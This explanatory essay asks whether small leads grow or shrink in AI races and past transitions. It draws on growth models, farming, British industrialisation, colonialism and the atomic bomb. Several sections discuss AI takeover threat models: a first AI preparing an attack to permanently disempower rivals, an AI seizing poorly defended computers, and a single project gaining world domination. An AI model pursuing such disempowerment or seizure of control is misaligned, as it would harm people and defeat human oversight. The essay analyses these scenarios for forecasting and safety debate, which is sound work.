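# Whether small leads grow or shrink in AI races and other technological transitions

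## What a lead is and how growth can change it

When several projects work towards the same powerful technology, one is usually slightly ahead. Writers on technology disagree about what happens to this lead during a transition. A transition is a change after which a technology or an economy grows much faster or can do a new kind of thing. The usual economic examples are the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, and the usual military example is the atomic bomb. Since 2008, much of the argument has been about artificial intelligence (AI).

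Suppose two projects are developing the same technology, and one is half a year ahead because its method is slightly better. After the transition, that lead might bring a short period of higher profits, or it might bring control of the whole industry or of much more. The outcome depends largely on how the technology's rate of improvement changes as it matures and how quickly the slower project can learn from the faster one.

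### Three measures of a lead

The clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level on some measure. The absolute gap is the leader's level minus the follower's, and the capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's at the same moment. If one factory makes 100 machines a day and another makes 80, the gap is 20 machines a day and the ratio is 1.25. If the slower factory needs three months to reach 100 a day, the clock-time lead is three months.

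When two projects follow the same path at different times, the capability ratio equals the factor by which the leader has grown during the clock-time lead. A half-year lead is a 5% advantage if capability rises 5% in that time, and a tenfold advantage if it rises tenfold. This is why people who worry about self-copying nanofactories can take a one-week lead seriously.

### Three growth curves

Suppose both projects follow the same law of growth, one starts half a year after the other, and neither learns from its rival. The clock-time lead then always stays at half a year. How the gap and the ratio change depends on the law of growth.

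| Growth law | Moment | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | Start | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| | Five years later | 32 | 22.6 | 9.4 | 1.41 |
| Reaching infinity at a finite date | 5 years before the leader's date | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| | 0.5 years before | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| | 0.05 years before | 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 11 |
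| Towards a ceiling of 100 | Early | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| | Halfway up | 50 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 1.21 |
| | Near the ceiling | 99 | 98.6 | 0.4 | 1.004 |

Under exponential growth, the level rises by the same percentage every year, so a leader who stays half a year ahead always leads by the same ratio. The absolute gap keeps growing in proportion to the levels. For example, if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output will still be eight times as large in a century (Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

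Some feedback processes speed up so much that, on paper, the level reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest formula of this kind is level = C/(T − t), where t is the present time, T is the date at which the level becomes infinite and C is a constant that sets the scale. If the follower obeys the same formula with a date half a year later, it always stays half a year behind. With time in years, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (T + 0.5 − t)/(T − t), or 1 + 0.5/(T − t). Five years before the leader's date the ratio is 1.1, which an outsider might not notice. It rises to 2 at half a year before that date and to 11 at 0.05 years, or about eighteen days, before it.

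A head start in size has the same effect here as a head start in time. In Forethought's version, each country's output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The formula goes to infinity at t = 1/(kY₀), which comes sooner for the larger economy, so its lead grows.

Growth towards a ceiling begins like exponential growth and then flattens. The leader levels off first while the follower keeps climbing, so the ratio returns to 1. In the middle of the climb, between levels 1 and 50, the absolute gap widens from 0.29 to 8.6 while the ratio falls from 1.41 to 1.21. A lead can also shrink in clock time while the ratio grows. If the follower in the runaway case somehow cut its delay from six months to three, the ratio half a year before the leader's date would be 1.5, up from 1.1 four and a half years earlier.

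All three curves come from one family of equations, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* for AI systems that help to build better ones. The speed of improvement is proportional to the present level raised to some power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 gives a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, such as C/(T − t) for a power of 2. The exponential equation gives an S-shaped curve with a ceiling if one subtracts a small term for overcrowding, which matters only at high levels. Which equation fits AI research depends on how much capability each further doubling of research effort adds.

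Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that growth would actually reach infinity, and expects that some limit would take over before the predicted date. A runaway curve might still cover many orders of magnitude of capability, even if it describes only a short stretch of time. The ratio between a leader and a follower can also widen on a curve that never reaches infinity. Ord points out that a slightly weaker feedback, in which speed is proportional to the level times its logarithm, produces such a curve, with growth that is still faster than exponential. The ratio between a leader and a follower half a year behind then increases without limit, because the level grows by a larger multiple in each half-year than in the one before. For a fixed lead in time, the ratio widens when the percentage rate of growth rises.

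If a runaway phase ends at a ceiling, a ratio of 11 or 100 is temporary, and the follower eventually reaches the same level. In that case, the lead matters only if the leader can do something lasting with it before the follower catches up.

### When the follower learns from the leader

In practice, followers copy leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leading and a following country in AI. In the model, the follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of an innovation from its originator to others. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the absolute gap each month, about a tenth in Gan's worked example, so the larger the gap, the more progress the follower gains from diffusion.

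This means separating two measures of a lead that were equal in the three curves above. The backward measure is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward measure is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind by the backward measure and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's position, but the mechanism applies more generally, so a follower that relies on copying needs longer to catch up than the backward measure suggests.

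In the same equation, copying can stop a lead from widening for ever. If the leader's speed exceeds the follower's own research speed by a constant amount, the absolute gap settles at the size where copying makes up the difference. It then grows again only if the leader's speed advantage increases or copying gets harder. In a simulation in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), closed laboratories with strong internal feedback and little exchange drift apart gradually over successive rounds of improvement.

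### What makes competitors' results vary

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this on a blog in late 2008. The institute published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Early in the debate, Hanson asked how much better the best product would be than the second best, the average or the worst if several firms competed to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed fifteen factors that could affect the answer.

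Firms' results vary more when their resources vary more, and resources diverge when earlier wins help a firm win again, which Hanson calls cumulative advantage. A firm can also gain by being first to seize a resource that costs much less to take and defend than it is worth. With more competitors, the best firm beats the runner-up by less and the average firm by more. Results also vary more the longer firms work, or the more they spend, before the market compares their products.

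The technology itself may be lumpy, which for Hanson means that its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Whoever gets those right can finish far ahead. A single lucky choice or insight matters much less when quality depends on thousands of small choices.

Ties between competitors can also affect a lead. When firms are interdependent, meaning they need inputs from each other, the winner's gains also benefit its suppliers. Information leaks let other firms copy the best one. Shared standards make leaked information easier to understand and use, while legal barriers can prevent firms from sharing inputs, standards or information. Firms that own large stakes in each other, or share values, may care less about who wins and may also share more information. Antitrust rules can stop a few firms from winning too much. The structure of the market also matters. Firms in separate niches may all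 survive, demand may respond strongly or weakly to quality, and network effects may draw users to the same product regardless of its quality.

Leaks and shared standards mostly shorten the clock-time lead. Cumulative advantage makes the leader's growth accelerate, so a given clock-time lead means a larger gap between the leader and its rivals.

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. "Structure Variance" is the degree to which competitors differ in design, which makes their results vary more and may also work against shared standards. "Recursivity" is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes its own structure. A better programming tool helps with writing programming tools, for example, whereas a better lawnmower does not help anyone design lawnmowers. He also thought that competitors share more when they have similar values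 and expect smoothly graded rewards, and less when they all seek one great prize. His other additions included binding agreements to share the proceeds, and exclusivity. As an example of exclusivity, an AI that took over the world's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out, whereas several actors can use a good design at once.

Yudkowsky put most weight on recursivity, structural variance and the self-improvement implied in cumulative advantage. He believed they explained why human brains came to dominate the planet and Douglas Engelbart did not. Hanson had used the example of Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an astonished audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson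 concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which no small team can supply. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because better text editing and a mouse do little to speed up the thinking of the people who design the next version.

The case fits both explanations, so it can't be used to decide between them. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers. Their disagreement is about how strong the feedback in AI research would be, and therefore which growth curve applies.

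### Abrupt arrival and large leads

A technology arrives gradually if useful weaker versions appear well before the full technology, in several places. It arrives abruptly if the step from little effect to very large effect takes less time than rivals need to respond. The common labels "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" tend to combine how abruptly a technology arrives with how large a lead it leaves, which are separate questions. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an influential example by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. Christiano also proposed a test of pace alone, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one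 year. This test doesn't measure the size of a lead, since an economy could pass it with one dominant company or with fifty equal ones.

People have good reason to connect an abrupt transition with a large lead. If the decisive step takes a month and the nearest rival is half a year behind, the leader finishes the step before the rival starts it. Nick Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence*. As Katja Grace summarizes it in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, even if its own acceleration has already begun. But the argument depends on the gap between projects as well as the speed of the step. If ten projects work from the same published methods and cross the threshold in the same week, the transition is abrupt for the world, but no project has much of a lead.

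*The polarity problem*, by the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, makes the separation explicit. In its model, the first powerful AI prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals, and the second prepares a defence. The attack is ready after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The defence is ready after the second AI's lag plus the takeoff time and the defence time. Both sums include the takeoff time, so it cancels, and a single AI prevails if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. With average values of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, in the same unit of time, a single AI is almost certain to prevail. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability is about 0.3%.

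The cancellation depends on both AIs needing the same amount of time for takeoff. Abruptness can also affect the result through the model's other terms, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that an AI that is already very advanced when it finishes takeoff would attack and defend faster. Even so, their model is a useful corrective to the habit of predicting the winner from the speed of the transition.

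### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (as quoted by Forethought). A project could have this advantage and decline to use it.

This requires far more than a large ratio over the runner-up, because the leader has to be able to overcome everyone else together, including any coalition that forms against it. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion below it that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of total output. One commenter objected that the team would not need to outproduce the whole economy,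 since controlling a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that a firm that grew rich without being strong would be more likely to have its assets confiscated. Grace noted that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone dominance, if its copies worked for many different owners.

Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to arrive abruptly and in one place. In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano about whether weaker AI would transform the world first, he said he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even a tenth of the impact. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not planes that flew slightly slower than the final one.

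Christiano thinks somebody will usually build a slightly worse version first, which will already have enormous effects, and many parties will share in those effects. He is somewhat unsure of this, and has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's view that AI will arrive gradually, but still sees a danger. If history runs ten times as fast as it did in the industrial revolution, he reasons, a three-year lead is worth what a thirty-year lead was worth then, and projects that hoard their ideas could build up such a lead. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040,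 according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In his June 2008 essay *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson predicted that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. He still expected only moderate differences between competitors, because early adopters seemed to have gained less from each transition than from the one before. He attributed this decline to people getting better at sharing information and coming to depend on each other over larger areas.

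## Whether the first farmers and industrial nations pulled away

Hanson used earlier transitions to forecast only moderate differences between competitors. He called this approach the outside view, a term he took from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Taking the outside view means forecasting an event from similar past events, while taking the inside view means working through the details of the case at hand. Hanson thought almost everyone who wrote about a future leap in machine intelligence took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors build up in that kind of reasoning.

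*Outside View of Singularity* lists four occasions when a faster mode of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a magazine article published that same month, quoted in *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), Hanson put each new growth rate at 60 to 250 times the previous one. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he mostly discusses why early adopters' gains might have fallen from one transition to the next, and does not measure how far they fell.

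### Why first movers might gain less each time

One explanation is that first movers have had fewer and fewer generations in which to multiply. Hanson supposes that they keep their advantage for a fixed share of the time the economy takes to double. For example, if the advantage lasts one full doubling and a farming economy doubles every 1,000 years, the first farmers keep it for forty generations of 25 years each. If they have 5% more surviving children per generation than their neighbours, their population grows about sevenfold relative to their neighbours'. If an industrial economy doubles every fifteen years, the first industrialists keep their advantage for less than one generation, and the same 5% increases their relative population by about 3%.

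People have also become better at sharing information, and the more easily others can adopt an idea, the less its inventors displace them. One species cannot copy another's brain, so a better brain spreads only if the species that has it displaces the others. But a farmer's neighbours can watch and imitate, and a factory owner can buy the new machine or hire the engineer who built it.

Hanson's last explanation is that competitors find it harder to displace one another when they rely on each other's trade. A country that sells cloth to its neighbours and buys their grain raises their incomes as it grows. Hanson treats Western Europe, not Britain, as the unit that industrialised. Britain started the process but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders. As trade connects larger areas, a small group is less likely to pull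 away alone.

Hanson considered the trends in sharing and interdependence fairly robust, but warned that the argument from generations would change if generation times changed. This is a serious weakness when the argument is applied to AI, because a computer can copy a program in minutes, so even a doubling time of one month could contain thousands of generations.

In his debate with Hanson that November, Yudkowsky objected to forecasting from past cases in this way. He accepted that past cases are the best guide when a new case has the same kind of causes, but argued that when the causes change, people end up disputing which past cases count as similar. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so he saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once minds running a million times faster did the engineering.

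Hanson thought there was a 25–50% chance that his series would not continue roughly as before. But he put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. A reader commenting on Hanson's essay pointed out that rivals can usually work out how a farm or a machine operates by examining it, but have much less to examine when a company keeps its AI's code on its own server.

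### The first farmers and the first industrial nation

Farming fits Hanson's pattern of large early gains. Khan's *The day of the farmer* summarises archaeologist Peter Bellwood's thesis that the first farmers multiplied rapidly and largely replaced the groups that did not farm. On this view, most people alive today descend from a very small number of cultures that took up farming around 10,000 years ago. Their lead became a lasting advantage in population, although several cultures shared it.

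Industrial growth began in England and then reached other parts of north-western Europe, as Voth recounts in *Culture and the Great Escape*. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's manufacturing output per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. His figures for the early years are rough, but they give an idea of how Britain's lead changed.

| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | Britain's level divided by Germany's |
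|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 1830 | 25 | 9 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 1860 | 64 | 15 | 21 | 4.3 |
| 1880 | 87 | 25 | 38 | 3.5 |
| 1900 | 100 | 52 | 69 | 1.9 |
| 1913 | 115 | 85 | 126 | 1.4 |

Britain's advantage over Germany more than doubled between 1800 and 1860, because Britain had begun to grow quickly and Germany had not. It then shrank as German industry took off. In 1860 Germany was roughly where Britain had been sixty years earlier. The lag fell to about fifty years by 1880 and a little over thirty by 1913, by which time the United States had overtaken Britain. Bairoch estimates that even at its height, around 1880, Britain produced less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods.

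This supports Hanson's view that Britain did not keep a large advantage over its neighbours, but only when measured over a long period. By 1860, Britain's lead over Germany had been growing for sixty years. If Britain could have used its fourfold advantage to do something irreversible, catching up later would not have helped Germany.

Countries caught up partly by copying the leader's inventions, but a country could also pass the leader by using a known technology more widely. According to an interview published by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI research institute, the United States succeeded because it adopted machine tools across more of its industries than Britain or Germany did. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained many, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry. In the United States, federal land grants helped the number of universities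 rise from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred within a few decades, and many set up technical programmes.

### How soon a technology arrives and how much people use it

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

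In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri extended the method to 25 technologies, from the mechanised spindle to the internet, in 139 countries. For each country they estimated the adoption lag, which is the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival, and the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology the country uses in the long run, after allowing for its income and the arrival date. On a graph of use over time, a late arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and low intensity moves it down. The curve is steepest just after arrival and then flattens, so its curvature indicates how long ago the technology arrived.

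New technologies came to reach non-Western countries almost as soon as Western ones, but non-Western countries fell further behind in how intensively they used them. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted trends imply an adoption lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, they imply lags of about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from 42 years to about three. Meanwhile, the intensity of use outside the West fell from about 55% of the Western level to about 24%. Intensity outside the West varied widely around this trend, and the date of invention accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

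These differences had large effects on income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three quarters of the increase. The late arrival of technologies in other countries explains much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and their less intensive use there explains the widening in the twentieth. A leader's advantage in output per person can therefore grow even when a follower's imitation lag is short and shrinking.

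*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged at an average of 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result, because the earlier study followed each technology as it spread, while Comin and Mestieri compared the long-run gaps left by technologies of different ages. The gap in telephone use can narrow every year even if computers leave a larger permanent gap than railways did.

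Mobile networks may have broken the pattern of widening gaps in use. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated the analysis in 2026 with 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They also found that developing economies fell further behind in intensity of use for inventions made before 1990. For mobile phone networks, the gap almost vanished. Intensity of use in developing economies was 110% of the level in advanced economies for second-generation networks, 98% for third-generation networks and 135% for fourth-generation networks. The average adoption lag was seven years for the third generation and two years for the fourth.

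The mobile figures measure how many people a network covers, not how much they use it, so a country where everyone has a signal but few can afford data would look more advanced than it is. Adopting a technology also differs from being able to make it. Fink and colleagues note that the United States' share of worldwide traffic to generative AI services fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% within a month. Use spread rapidly, but this doesn't indicate how long another country would need to build such a service.

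### Western Europe and the regions it colonised

The evidence that leads shrink looks much weaker when countries outside the industrial world are included. European states colonised large parts of Asia and Africa while Germany was catching up with Britain. On Bairoch's scale, Indian manufacturing per head fell from 7 in 1750 to 1 in 1900, while Britain's rose from 10 to 100. Britain's level therefore went from less than one and a half times India's to a hundred times India's.

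Hanson's account allows for this, since he wrote that Western Europe gained substantially on outsiders. But his conclusion then depends on the unit of comparison. No single factory owner used the steam engine to dominate Britain. Britain gained a temporary lead over its neighbours, and a group of industrial countries gained control over much of the rest of the world. The historical record suggests that rivals can close the gap if AI companies are like neighbouring European states, but that followers would fare much worse if one company or country has the kind of advantage over them that industrial Europe had over its colonies.

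How economists group countries also affects the size of the gap they measure. Comin and Mestieri use economic historian Angus Maddison's 2004 list of Western countries. It includes Japan, which had caught up by then, so it probably overstates how far the original leaders pulled ahead of the original followers. The list also includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where European settlers displaced much of the earlier population. That displacement began before industry but continued into the industrial age, so it doesn't fit easily with an account in which newcomers share ideas instead of replacing people.

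A weaker version of Hanson's claim still seems reasonable. The first industrial countries did not replace most of humanity the way Bellwood thinks the first farmers did, and many other countries eventually adopted their technologies. But "moderate inequality" poorly describes a period in which a few states ruled much of the world.

### Kokotajlo's argument from a thirty-year lead

Kokotajlo drew a different lesson from the industrial age. He asked how far ahead the leading country would have needed to be, rather than how far ahead it was. He compared countries' military strength using Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier.

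His evidence was mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A group of fighter planes could keep defeating planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He thought any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way. From this he concluded that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.

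Christiano expected progress to be 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial revolution. At that speed, the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage would shrink to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology companies quite often lead their rivals by about a year.

Readers questioned the thirty-year figure. One argued that the German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would soon run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not supply it. Another pointed out that the figure came from large countries. A project spending a billion dollars a year has about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would need to double about seventeen times to match it, whereas a great power starts only a few doublings away. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's resources when he landed, yet ruled it three years later.

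Naval history also supports the argument less than it first appears to. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain launched its own the following year. Older fleets quickly lost their value, but no country gained control of the seas as a result, because France's lead lasted only about a year.

Kokotajlo therefore had to explain how one project could get far enough ahead. Critics objected that the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied with a toy model in which each project chooses whether to publish the ideas it discovers, so that everyone can use them, or hoard them for its own use.

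Suppose the public pool contains 1,000 ideas, the leader keeps another 100 secret, and each of nine rivals keeps a different 80 secret. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival 1,080, so the leader is ahead of every rival even though the rivals have 720 private ideas between them. If having more ideas makes research faster, the leader's advantage in ideas grows. But if the rivals pooled all their ideas, each would have 1,720, far more than the leader.

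Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to organise because AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, and could itself gain a decisive advantage.

Secrets can also escape through leaks, spies or products that rivals can copy. During the industrial revolution, England passed laws to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and would need to keep them for only a few years. He did not expect a 10- to 100-fold speedup in research to make leaks more frequent or investors less patient by the same factor. At the time, the AI company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and relying on its parent company for money.

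In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing early in the transition but keep using public research. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He compared this with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach the thirty-year mark only if progress were sixty times faster.

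Christiano's main objection was that companies sell their technology to pay for more research, so a project that refused to sell would fall behind. Investors might support it for a while, but in an economy growing very quickly they would soon be poor compared with the owners of the companies that sold. He agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and other political means.

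### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in clock time. Suppose the leader hoards 100 ideas and the follower 10, so the leader is 90 ideas ahead. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 300 ideas a year, it needs only 0.3 years. The leader is still 90 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has fallen by nine tenths. To be three years ahead at the faster pace, it would need a lead of 900 ideas.

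The result depends on where new ideas come from. If every project shares nothing and follows the same path, the leader's advantage, measured in time, stays constant, as it does on the three growth curves. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they speed up.

He then considers a leader that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from the public pool. In the car analogy, most of the acceleration now comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Say the leader begins 90 ideas ahead and the follower gains 30 a year, so the lead is three years. During the transition, both projects receive 900 public ideas, the leader finds 100 more of its own, and the follower finds 80. The lead grows to 110 ideas. But if the follower now gains 300 ideas a year, it can cover that distance in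 about four and a half months.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that such leads were reasonably common, but he no longer thought he had shown that a project was likely to keep its lead.

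Part of the argument could still hold if leaks do not speed up along with research. If each private discovery stays secret for one year, however fast research goes, a project that makes 10 a year will have about 10 secrets at any time, and one that makes 100 a year will have about 100. The number of secrets then grows in proportion to the pace of research, so the leader's lead in time does not shrink as the pace rises. Kokotajlo had this in mind when he argued that spying and staff moves depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research. After the correction he still thought this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier transitions, but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be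 far enough ahead.

Asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo answered "maybe". His original assumption already suggests that it does. If a country needed a thirty-year lead when rivals gained 30 ideas a year, it needed a lead of 900 ideas. If a three-year lead is enough when they gain 300 a year, it still needs 900. On that assumption, the leader in the example has gone from 10% to about 12% of the lead it needs, even though its lead in time has shrunk sharply, so faster progress by itself has hardly helped or harmed it.

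The answer would be different if the leader needed a fixed amount of time to use its ideas, for example to build factories or train an army. A lead of four and a half months might then be too short, however many ideas it contained. Kokotajlo suggested checking whether the number of years a country needed for dominance had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas produced per year, but he had no data to do so.

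## The atomic bomb and its four-year lead

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two more to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had a weapon that released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, and the bomb has become the standard example of a technology that arrived abruptly. It also bears on how much time a leader needs to turn an advantage into something lasting, a question Kokotajlo's argument left open.

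### The threshold in a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each split atom that split another. A chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

A very small difference in k therefore has a large effect. Suppose one pile of uranium has a k of 0.9994 and another 1.0006, and each starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 10,000 rounds of splitting, the first pile has two or three neutrons left and the second has about 400,000.

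The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team crossed this threshold in December 1942, in a reactor built under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) recounts that they raised k in small steps. Uranium atoms kept splitting spontaneously and starting new chains, but these chains died out, so at each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last adjustment, k was 1.0006 and the radiation kept climbing, as Fermi had predicted. It doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

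Yudkowsky uses the reactor to show how continuous progress can have a discontinuous effect. In his 2021 discussion of takeoff speeds with Christiano, he agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but only an hour before, and said that earlier nuclear systems had produced hardly any power. He thought a self-improving AI would grow less regularly than a chain reaction, because it would have to invent a new improvement each time, while neutrons repeat the same step. Fermi could calculate where the threshold lay. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile.

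A threshold like this makes the capability ratio a poor guide to how far behind a follower is. If two teams were one day's work apart, their piles would look almost the same until the first team crossed the threshold. The ratio between the two radiation levels would then grow as long as the first team let its reaction run, even though the second team was still only a day behind. The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* calls nuclear weapons a "binary technology" for a similar reason, since a country either has them or doesn't, while electricity and cars don't spread that way.

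### The jump in explosive power

Criticality explains why a single pile suddenly becomes active, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that it explains much less about why nuclear weapons were so much more effective than earlier explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 five million times. Older explosives also work by chain reactions, but they release chemical energy. Nuclear energy is far more concentrated, and no energy source falls between the two.

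Grace argues that progress would have been rapid even if no threshold had stopped people from building small, feeble nuclear weapons first. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of atoms, only in 1938. If nuclear weapons had improved steadily from then until 1945, each of those years would still have contained about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

The timing of the discovery mattered more, because the bomb was already worth an enormous effort when people first realised they could build it. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* No enthusiasts had been making poor nuclear weapons on small budgets. Once governments took the idea seriously, it seemed to deserve a large share of national income. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that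 built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* finds that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, and describes the bomb as the clearest exception. The first laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over TNT, but the laser was not very useful. Its inventor was free to build something impractical and improve it later. The Manhattan Project, working in wartime with extremely scarce material, had to solve many of the practical problems before its first test.

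### How AI Impacts measured jumps

To find out how unusual such cases are, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. The suggestions came from friends, readers, questions on social media and a cash reward for good examples, and 38 trends had enough data to study. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers deliberately looked for jumps, so the share they found is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

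The researchers measured jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if one of them judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

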